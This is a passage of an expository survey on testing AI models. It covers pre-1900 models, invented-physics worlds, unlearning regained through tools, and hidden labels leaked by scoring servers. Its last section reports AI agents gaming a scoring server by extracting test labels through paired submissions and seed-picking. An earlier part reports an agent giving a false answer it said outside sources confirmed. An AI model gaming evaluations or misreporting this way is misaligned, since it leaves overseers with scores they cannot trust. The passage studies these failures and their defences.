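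The results say less about how well the models understand programming. All the correct solutions were single-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best-known case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the first function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It could also be a lucky edit, since a model that finds the right change in only 1 percent of its attempts has a good chance of finding it at least once in 100:

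1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing how often the model made that change and how often it made useless ones.

### A pre-1900 model and modern physics

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, chose 1900 as the cutoff for GPT-1900 (also known as Machina Mirabilis) so that he could test it on quantum theory and both theories of relativity. The model has about 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens. Hla filtered the text to remove later material. In the table above, the model recalled only two or three of 1,246 later events, which suggests that the filter worked fairly well. But it also recalled few earlier events, so it may contain more later knowledge than the test could detect.

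In Hla's experiments, the model occasionally came close to a modern idea. Zhang Jiaxin reports that when Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's idea that light comes in discrete packets of energy. But most of its answers failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

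GPT-1900 succeeded with a lot of help from modern models. One wrote questions for the later stages of its training and judged the answers. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from responses that modern models had written without a vocabulary limit like the one Luo's team used for TypewriterLM. Modern knowledge could therefore have entered through the wording of the questions, the example responses and the judgments of its answers, even if Hla's filter had caught every document written after the cutoff.

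The test prompts also helped by supplying the decisive observations. A physicist in 1900 knew of many unexplained results and had to work out which ones mattered. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that major advances often start from a few anomalies for which someone invents a new kind of explanation. If a prompt contains only the anomalies that later proved important, its author has already done much of the selection. One of Hla's prompts even used the elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration. This is part of the reasoning that led Einstein to general relativity, not an observation from before 1900.

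The prompts also listed assumptions that the model should doubt. If classical physics rested on 20 equally doubtful assumptions and only one had to be dropped, finding it would take log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information. A list of four that included that assumption would leave log₂ 4 = 2 bits to find, so it would supply more than half of the information. Benrimoh and colleagues' rule against hints would exclude such a list.

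Hla's most informative result is that GPT-1900 favored classical concepts over those of the new physics before any modern model had taken part in the training. One would expect the opposite if his collection had contained a lot of later physics. This makes it more likely that the modern model contributed to the later successes.

The result is inconclusive. A model that only continues text tends to imitate its sources, and Hla's sources were classical. The later training might have taught it to reason from observations instead of repeating familiar explanations, without giving it any new physics. A better control would repeat that training with questions and ratings from a model that had also been trained on nothing written after 1900. If the modern ideas then disappeared, they probably came from the modern teacher.

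Hla is cautious about the results, and he also ran a check without the listed assumptions. This check can show how much the model depended on the list, but not what the model would do unaided, because removing the list doesn't undo the training with a modern model or the choice of which observations to present.

The model's failures are just as hard to interpret, because GPT-1900 has only 3.3 billion parameters and little training text, and is weak by current standards at tasks that have nothing to do with history. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. That model would still be far less capable than those that now prove new theorems, so the Einstein test can't yet measure what a frontier model would have discovered in 1900.

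### Invented physics

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes another way to test for discovery, by placing current models in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Real physics can stay in the training data because it is not what the models have to discover.

Dong Zhang tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). Each model received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to work out rules that explained them, restate the rules so that someone else could apply them, predict outcomes in new situations, and finally review its own work. Each model made five attempts in each of three worlds.

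Before collecting any results, Zhang saved the prompts, the scoring criteria and his own predictions in a file with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change, such as loosening the criteria after seeing the answers. He ran each stage in a fresh session and gave the model only its earlier written answers, so its hidden reasoning could not carry over between stages.

An attempt passed only if the model found the rules, restated them correctly and got every prediction right. In the first two worlds, the model's set of rules also had to be well organized. The self-review didn't count toward passing.

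| World | Main law | Found the rules | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A push determines an object's speed, not its acceleration | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | Objects seek their natural place, and heavier ones fall faster | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent per second | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The pass rates understate how often the models discovered something. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made correct predictions in all five attempts, but three attempts failed because the rules were repetitive or poorly organized. With only five attempts per model, the differences between models are uncertain.

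Two of the three worlds are invented, but the third, Aristotle's mechanics, is a real historical theory that appears many times in models' training data, usually with an explanation of why it is wrong. Zhang invented the F = mv world, but it resembles the old and common belief that an object needs a constant push to keep moving. A model may recognize the idea even if these exact observations were not in its training data.

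Decay World is less familiar, and there real physics came back as a source of errors. The models never got the direction of a change wrong in 60 numerical predictions, but in 23 of them they got the size wrong, typically by applying a relation from ordinary physics. Often, they assumed that energy was the quantity that decayed. In one of Zhang's observations, a weight on a spring swings 10 centimeters at first, and 100 seconds later it swings

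10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 centimeters.

In ordinary physics, the energy of a spring is proportional to the square of the swing. If energy were what shrank by 1 percent per second, the swing would be

10 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6.0 centimeters.

A leak of modern physics can therefore raise a model's score in the Einstein test, but the same knowledge can lower its score in an invented world, where the model has to resist familiar relations as well as find new ones. A low score in Decay World may reflect trouble setting aside known physics more than an inability to discover laws.

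Knowing real physics can also help a model recover part of a hidden law. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a substance absorbs. All 14 models recovered the published form of the law, but none recovered the full hidden version. A test that gave credit for the familiar part would overstate how much the models had discovered.

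Zhang also used modern models as judges, but these judges weren't used to train the tested models, so their preferences could not leak into the answers. The judges could still get the scores wrong. When the two disagreed about Aristotelian mechanics, human review supported the OpenAI judge in 14 of 17 cases. When they disagreed about the F = mv world, it supported the Claude judge in 10 of 12. Zhang therefore had a person settle the disagreements before he reported the results.

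As in Hla's prompts, the designer chose observations that were sufficient to reveal the law. Other tests leave more of that choice to the model. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents design their own experiments in simulated worlds with unusual physics, and the best models correctly explained about half of the worlds within five attempts. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) requires agents both to identify the altered laws and to support them with evidence from their own exploration. GPT-6 Astra did both 16.7 percent of the time, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 identified the laws correctly 16.7 percent of the time, but never with sufficient evidence. Checking the evidence helps guard against lucky guesses and remembered answers.

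Zhang released all his prompts and the models' responses. Later models may be trained on them, as with other published test records, so testing those models would require a new world.

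## Removed knowledge regained through documents and tools

Developers can filter training data by subject as well as by date, for example so that a model knows biology but little about dangerous pathogens. They can also try to erase a subject from a trained model. Their usual reasons are safety, privacy and copyright. In both cases, evaluators have to check whether the knowledge is gone, and the result can change completely when the model is allowed to read documents or use tools.

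### Filtering and unlearning

Training-data filtering removes documents about a subject before training begins. It is expensive because it requires training a new model from scratch. Unlearning is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from an existing model, and it costs far less.

Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains the material to erase, and a retain set, which contains material to keep. Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

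L = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r.

Here L_f and L_r measure the model's errors on the forget set and the retain set, and the two λs set how much each counts. The minus sign means training pushes the model toward errors on the forget set. Other methods teach the model to answer that it doesn't know, or to prefer a made-up answer.

The usual test is closed-book, meaning that the model answers questions alone, without documents or tools. Developers hope for a low score on the forget set and an unchanged score on the retain set. But a low closed-book score doesn't settle which of three things is true of the model:

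- It lacks the fact, because its weights (another name for its parameters) don't contain it.
- It can't use the fact, even when the fact is in its input.
- It can't reach the fact, because no channel available to it supplies the fact.

A model trained on filtered data may lack a fact but still find it with a search engine and use it. If a model has been clumsily unlearned, it may be unable to repeat a fact from a page it is given, even though the fact is still somewhere in its weights.

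In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued that even if a fact is perfectly removed from a model, a user can reintroduce it through the prompt. They imagine a developer who erases the concept of a tiger. The model still has to know about cats, size and stripes to discuss other animals, so a user can restore the concept by explaining that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Removing those simpler ideas too would damage what the model knows about zebras.

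### What filtering removed

O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* gives the clearest evidence on filtering, because it compares models that were identical except for whether their training data was filtered. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The strong version discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data. In a weaker version, used for the last stage of training, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.

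The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. The research group EleutherAI lists the scores on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where it released the models.

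| Model | Multiple choice, % | Answers rated separately, % | General knowledge (MMLU), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strong filter, weaker in last stage | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.49 | 29.09 | 43.61 |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately, but 9 or 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions. The difference may come from remaining shortcuts in the questions, or from general biology knowledge that helps rule out wrong options.

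Circuit breaking, a treatment applied after training, scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. It probably left most of the knowledge in the model's weights, even though it lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions more than filtering did. When the models were trained further on text about the missing subject, the model with circuit breaking returned to roughly its original level after only a little training, probably too little to teach it the subject afresh. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after the full 10,000 steps, which covered about 300 million tokens.

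O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models resist retraining, since enough good data would eventually teach any model the subject. Their models were also small and weak by current standards. However, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They tested this on medicine, a harmless subject, by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This slowed their largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute.

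*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the subject during the original training. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training text as a model trained with filtering alone. Needing a lot of text to relearn a subject is good evidence that a model lacks knowledge of it, but doesn't show what the model can do with a document about that subject.

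### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know the answers, while a non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book, then open-book with the relevant abstract in its input.

The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstracts but almost matched the unfiltered model when given them. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even when given the answer. The filtered models lacked the knowledge but could use it when it was supplied, while circuit breaking had mainly impaired the ability to use it.

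O'Brien and colleagues point out that the open-book test corresponds to a search tool that always finds the right page and returns nothing misleading. It doesn't test whether a model can find that page, and these models could hardly have worked as search agents because they had no training in following instructions. The questions are also designed to be easy with the abstract at hand, so the result shows that the models could read off an answer. Harder tasks may require background knowledge that one abstract doesn't supply, and the filtered models' slightly lower open-book scores are consistent with that.

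### Unlearned models that cannot use what they read

Unlearning can unintentionally damage a model's ability to use the removed information when it appears in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the experiment's training data. The team asked the models about the forgotten authors first without help and then with the correct answer in the prompt.

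All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied answer, and with three of them the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, scored close to zero. In one example, the prompt explained how an author drew on his childhood in Kuwait, and a model unlearned with RMU, a leading method, replied with repeated syllables. Peng and colleagues attribute such failures to methods that directly penalize the forgotten answers, because the penalty can spread to the same words when they come from the prompt. A method that trained the model toward alternative answers did less damage but also removed less recall.

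Their remedy adds a third term to the training formula:

L = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C.

*C* measures how far the model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. Making *C* small preserves the model's ability to use the fact. When the prompt supplied the fact, a judge model's score for the answers, averaged over three methods, rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Scores without the fact changed by only two or three points out of 100, so a method can suppress recall of a fact without removing the model's ability to use it.

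### Scores with working tools

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether unlearned models could recover the removed facts on their own. They used the benchmarks RWKU, which covers real public figures, and the Books part of MUSE, which covers the Harry Potter novels. The models ran as agents that could search the web and Wikipedia and had access to local databases of biographies and book passages.

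The RWKU score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response in the same order. MUSE has its own score for knowledge of the books. The table shows scores on forgotten material. The unlearning method is negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. The last column includes the team's remedy.

| Benchmark and model | Original, alone | Unlearned, alone | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools | Remedy, with tools |
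|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

Tools raised even the original models' scores by 5 to 29 points, so part of the rise in the unlearned models' scores, which Chen and colleagues describe as a recovery of forgotten knowledge, comes from facts the models never knew. A better measure is how much difference unlearning still makes when the original and unlearned models both have tools. For Qwen3-8B, unlearning lowered the score by 29.9 points without tools but by only 0.7 with them, so it had almost no effect on what a user of the agent could learn. For Qwen3-4B on MUSE, about half of the difference remained with tools.

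The team also measured the effects of the tools and the scaffold separately. The unlearned Qwen3-4B scored 44.6 on RWKU without the agent scaffold, 45.8 in the scaffold with every tool disabled, and 68.6 with the tools enabled, so nearly all of the increase came from the tools.

### Training an agent not to look

Removing the tools would make the agent less useful for everything else, and a developer who releases a model's weights can't control which tools other people attach. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second stage that trains the unlearned model in a simulated agent environment. When a question concerns forgotten material, a judge model gives the highest reward if the agent declines to answer, a lower reward if it searches for the answer, and the lowest if it reveals the answer. On other questions, the judge rewards correct answers and penalizes unnecessary refusals.

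This reduced the tools' contribution to Qwen3-4B's RWKU score from 22.8 points to 2.4. The agent still called a tool on 63.6 percent of the questions about forgotten material, compared with 76.6 percent before, and the facts were still available through the tools. The training must therefore have worked mostly by making the agent write worse search queries or leave out what the searches found.

An agent can get a low score by answering wrongly instead of declining to answer. When asked who wrote a story collection that influenced Stephen King, the trained agent searched a film database, found nothing useful, and named Ramsey Campbell. It said that "external knowledge" confirmed this, although the right answer was H. P. Lovecraft. The benchmark counts this false answer as successful forgetting.

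The remedy also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on related facts the model was supposed to keep, from 60.6 to 55.8. To check that the agent hadn't just memorized its training questions, the team held back 19 questions about King. The second stage lowered the score on those questions from 52.6 to 36.8, which is encouraging, but they cover only one person.

### A search tool that lowered scores

Lin, Xu and colleagues appear to have found the opposite in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (October 2026). They used three methods to unlearn 10 of TOFU's 200 invented authors from two models, then gave the models a memory store, a search tool or both. The memory store placed saved records about authors directly in the prompt. The search tool ran offline on a local collection of author profiles.

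The table averages their results over the three methods. The scores are token-level F1, which compares the words in the response with those in the reference answer.

| Model and help | Forgotten authors, % | Retained authors, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, alone | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| with memory | 40.9 | 62.6 |
| with search | 15.9 | 21.6 |
| with both | 17.9 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, alone | 19.9 | 25.3 |
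| with memory | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| with search | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| with both | 23.2 | 53.7 |

Memory raised the forgotten-author score in five of the six combinations of model and method. Search lowered it in all six, but it also lowered the scores for retained authors, whom the models were supposed to know. The search collection came from the same profiles as the memory records, and those records had helped considerably. The models could therefore use text about retained authors when it was in the prompt, so the problem was somewhere in the search process.

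With search, Qwen3-8B left up to 58 percent of its answers blank. Once, when asked about the writer Raven Marais, it described the childhood of another invented author. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always answered, but less accurately. Lin and colleagues suggest that for Llama, the search results may have conflicted with the changes unlearning made to the weights. That explanation fits the forgotten authors better than the retained ones. The researchers didn't run the original models with search, so it isn't clear that unlearning contributed to the failure.

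The scoring may also have contributed. F1 penalizes extra words, while Chen and colleagues' RWKU score doesn't. One of their agents answered a question whose reference answer was "Different Seasons" with a 16-word sentence ending in that title. Under the RWKU score, this is worth 1. Under F1, it is worth

2 × 2 / (16 + 2) ≈ 0.22.

F1 also penalizes a short correct answer if the reference is long, so search could have caused part of the drop by changing response length.

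The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. The tools in Chen and colleagues' experiments worked, as the higher scores on related retained facts show, and they largely undid the effect of unlearning. Lin and colleagues' tool failed even for facts that nobody had tried to remove, so their experiments couldn't show whether a working tool would restore the removed facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on retained authors limit what they can conclude about recovery through tools.

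Their memory result is harder to interpret. Averaged over both models, memory raised the score by about 22 points for retained authors but only 4 for forgotten ones. The store may have held little about the forgotten authors. According to one figure caption, the memory and search stores contained no record of them, although the dataset description covers all 200 authors. Or the records may have been there but the unlearned models couldn't use them, as Peng and colleagues found with the same questions and one of the same models. Putting each fact directly in the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

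The results with both memory and search show why a control without tools is useful. In that condition, Qwen3-8B unlearned by one method scored 36.9 on questions about forgotten authors, compared with 30.1 with memory alone, but it called the search tool on only 0.5 percent of those questions. The search results therefore can't explain the increase, which probably came from the change in set-up or prompt.

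### Choosing a test for the deployment

An unlearned model that repeats a forgotten fact from a page it has just read can be succeeding or failing, depending on the deployment. Peng and colleagues count this as success, because a user who supplies a book chapter or personal record expects the model to use it. Chen and colleagues count it as failure, because they assume the developer must keep the fact from being disclosed at all. Evaluators have to decide which requirement applies before they can interpret the score.

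| Deployment | What matters | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A service where the model answers from memory | Whether it recalls the subject | Closed-book |
| A service that gives approved users a restricted library | Whether it lacks the subject but can use the library | Closed-book and open-book |
| An agent with search or stored memory | Whether it can reach and use the subject | The full agent, with and without its tools |
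| Weights that anyone can download | All three | Closed-book, open-book, further training and working tools |

A model trained without material on a subject can still use information about it from documents it is given. This limits filtering as a safeguard but is useful when some people should have access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter a sensitive subject out of a model's training data and give trusted researchers access to a database about it. Circuit breaking would be a poor choice for this arrangement, because the researchers' model couldn't use the database.

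Tests of a full agent also need to run the original model with the same tools and include questions about retained material. Without the original model, evaluators can't tell how much difference the removal makes once the agent has tools. If the tools don't help with retained facts, a low score on removed facts isn't evidence that the agent can't recover them.

A high score with search doesn't necessarily mean that a model with downloadable weights adds much danger. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool easily finds the material, a person could use the tool without the model. Measuring the model's contribution would require comparing people who have only the search tool with people who have both.

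## Hidden labels recovered from a scoring server

A label is the correct category for an item in a dataset, such as "works" or "fails" for a piece of code. Many machine-learning tests give participants the items, withhold the labels, and return a score for each set of predictions. The design permits this feedback, as it permits a simulator's output in an experiment, but participants can also learn something about the labels from the score. AI agents exploited this in a 2026 Anthropic experiment on weak-to-strong supervision.

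### Weak teachers and strong students

In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong model on labels written by a weaker model and withhold the true labels. This is a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the true labels and used its performance as the ceiling for the student.

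The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak teacher scores 70 percent on the test, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is (75 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.5. EleutherAI points out that a student scores 0 if it copies its teacher perfectly, including the mistakes. When Burns and colleagues used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to teach GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent.

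A student can beat its teacher only if it already knows something about the task. The strong models that Burns and colleagues used had read a great deal of text by people who could do such tasks well. The researchers worried that this made the models' abilities unusually easy to bring out, and called the problem "pretraining leakage". A superhuman model's best abilities might be harder to bring out, because no person has demonstrated them in writing.

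The team also admitted to checking its methods against the true labels many times during development. As a precaution, it held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same research problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a small open-weight model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was another with 4 billion. On the main dataset, the student had to judge which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

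The researchers removed the true labels for both the training and the test items from the agents' sandboxes. An agent sent its test predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Agents could submit as often as they liked, and they shared findings on a forum. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was therefore "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, not to measure the final one.

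### The shortcuts

The agents raised the score in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In one dataset, the task was to judge whether solutions to math problems were correct. An agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to always choose that answer.

Another dataset covered the same question for code. Wen and colleagues had collected the code from several language models so that the student couldn't rely on one model's style. An agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which groups were more often right. The researchers don't explain how it compared the groups' accuracy, but it could have used the weak teacher's labels or the server's scores. Agents also wrote tests for the code and ran it to see whether it worked.

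In each case, the agent replaced the weak teacher with a better source of labels. The PGR then measures how good that source is instead of how much a strong model can learn from a weak one. Tests on harder problems didn't expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held there.

Other shortcuts depended on the server's replies. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds. A seed determines the random choices made during training, so the same method gives slightly different models with different seeds. The agent kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

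Agents also extracted labels directly. They submitted both possible answers for one test item, left every other prediction unchanged, and checked which submission had the higher PGR. They did this for the five predictions they estimated to be most uncertain.

### What the shortcuts did to the result

The 0.97 is for the chat dataset, so the math and code shortcuts couldn't have produced it. Wen and colleagues chose that dataset for the main runs because it was harder to exploit. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the hacks don't invalidate the results because the team "detected and disqualified these entries", but its examples are from math and code. Neither account reports how much picking seeds or extracting labels raised the scores on the chat dataset.

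Suppose the test has 1,000 items, the teacher gets 70 percent right and the ceiling is 80 percent. Correcting five wrong answers raises accuracy by 0.005 and the PGR by 0.05. An agent would probably have guessed about half of its most uncertain items correctly anyway, so the gain in PGR would be closer to 0.025.

Picking the best seed could add more. If accuracy varies by chance between seeds with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 100 seeds will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 1.25 points of accuracy, or 0.125 of PGR. Neither trick, used once, would explain a rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, but the agents could repeat both because they had unlimited submissions.

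*AIRA_2* (2026) discusses earlier experiments on MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions and can win medals. Choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

Testing the agents' methods on new data gives better evidence that they found something real. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat dataset to the other datasets, adjusting only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. If the researchers chose the settings by test score, these figures are somewhat too high as well.

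The transfer to a production model was much weaker. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training infrastructure, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic tried only one method there and describes it as the agents' most effective, but it apparently wasn't the best. Wen and colleagues report that it had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat dataset, while another method had reached 0.93. The method needed a usable signal from Sonnet's own preferences between responses, and the researchers suspect that their simple way of measuring those preferences was at fault. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models. A method can exploit such features without any leaked labels, so the failed transfer doesn't show that leaks had inflated the 0.97.

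### How much a score reveals

Consider again a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items. Changing one answer raises accuracy by 0.001 if the new answer is right and lowers it by 0.001 if it is wrong, so the direction of the change reveals the label. If the ceiling and the weak teacher differ by 0.1, the PGR moves by

0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01.

A PGR reported to two decimal places is enough to recover a label because dividing by the gap magnifies the effect of each answer. A smaller gap magnifies it more.

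An agent that changes one answer at a time needs 1,001 submissions to recover all the labels for 1,000 items, but faster methods exist. Accuracy on those items can take 1,001 values, so one score can carry up to log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits, while a yes-or-no label is one bit.

Other scoring rules make it easier to recover several labels at once. Under log-loss, a common one, participants submit a probability for each category, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct one. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items and three categories. The participant chooses probabilities so that the penalty for the first item is 2, 1 or about 0.7, depending on its true category, and the penalty for the second is 8, 4 or about 0.02. If the server returns an average penalty of 3, the total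 is 6, which is possible only as 2 + 4, so the participant learns both labels from one score.

Whitehill used this method in a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants had to sort 512 medical images into three categories. He recovered all 512 labels in 98 submissions, mostly six at a time, without training a model on the images. His perfect score ranked fourth of 848. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) describes how an attack on AUC, another common measure, can reveal a few labels with certainty.

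These attacks use only replies that the design permits, so they don't violate the condition for a sealed test, I(W; O | X, R) = 0.

### Rounding and submission caps

If the server rounds accuracy to the nearest percentage point, changing one answer in 1,000 usually leaves the reported score the same. (With a gap of 0.1, rounding PGR to one decimal place has the same effect.) But an agent can first adjust other answers until the true score is next to a rounding boundary, where changing a single answer is enough to change the reported score.

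Rounding also fails against a method that doesn't target any particular label. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, consider a participant who submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50 percent, and takes their majority vote on each item. If the server scores 4,000 items, the kept submissions average about 50.6 percent correct. With 400 submissions, about 200 are kept, and by a rough calculation their majority vote is right about 57 percent of the time. On items the server doesn't score, the vote is right only half the time.

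The attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where *n* is the number of scored items. For 4,000 items, this is about 0.016, and Kaggle rounded scores much more finely, to 0.00001. Rounding coarsely enough to interfere with the attack would also hide many real improvements. An honest researcher can unintentionally do the same thing as the attacker by combining whichever models happened to score well.

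Submission caps limit how many replies the server gives but not how precise they are. Kaggle allowed Whitehill five submissions a day, which only meant that his attack took at least 20 days. Wen and colleagues found that only very strict caps, of around 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of work, stopped their agents' hacks. Such a strict cap would also deprive the agents of most of the feedback they need for legitimate research. With any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks.

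### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt instead propose a method called the Ladder, which returns a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. If the best accuracy so far is 80 percent and the margin is one percentage point, submissions that score 79, 80.1 and 80.9 percent all get the reply "80", so changing a single answer usually reveals nothing. Accuracy can rise by a full point at most 100 times, which limits how often the server can release a new score.

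Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for *k* submissions and *n* items. With ordinary scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions on 4,000 items multiplies that error by 10 but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 11 percent.

The Ladder's guarantee requires a lot of data, however. For 1,000 submissions on 1,000 items, leaving out constant factors, the limit is

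(ln 1,000,000 / 1,000)^(1/3) ≈ 0.24,

more than twice the gap of 0.1 between teacher and ceiling in the example. This is a worst case, and ordinary errors would be much smaller. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the limit by adding randomness, so that it shrinks like 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own margin by comparing each submission with the previous best, item by item. The margin shrinks as the two become more similar. This suits honest work, because a small difference between two similar models is easier to detect, but it weakens the protection against an agent that changes only a few answers. If the agent changes two answers in 1,000 and both changes are right, accuracy rises by 0.002, while the margin is only about 0.0014. The server then reports an improvement, which confirms both labels. This version withstood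 the majority-vote attack in Blum and Hardt's simulation, but that attack starts from random submissions rather than nearly identical ones. They describe the version's significance test as mainly heuristic.

Several agents working together can also weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Nine agents that share a forum are like one participant with nine accounts, so the server should keep a single best score for the whole team.

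Coarse feedback needn't slow research down. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest through the Ladder, the rankings barely changed, although that contest had already shown little overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude agents even less feedback, telling them only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as agents that received full scores, or slightly better.

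In part of this study, Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The replies up to the seventh improvement can form only about 14 million patterns, which is less than 24 bits of information. With 5,000 validation items, this limit guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the last best score is within about 4.7 percentage points of the model's true accuracy. A more precise calculation roughly halves that margin for highly accurate models.

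### Submitting a model instead of answers

Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting even when agents received full scores for up to several hundred rounds. Their prompt was neutral, and their agents had no copies of the validation items. The agents requested scores for trained models, so they couldn't directly change the answer on one chosen item, as Wen and colleagues' agents did. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the agents overfitted heavily. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on data the agents had never used.

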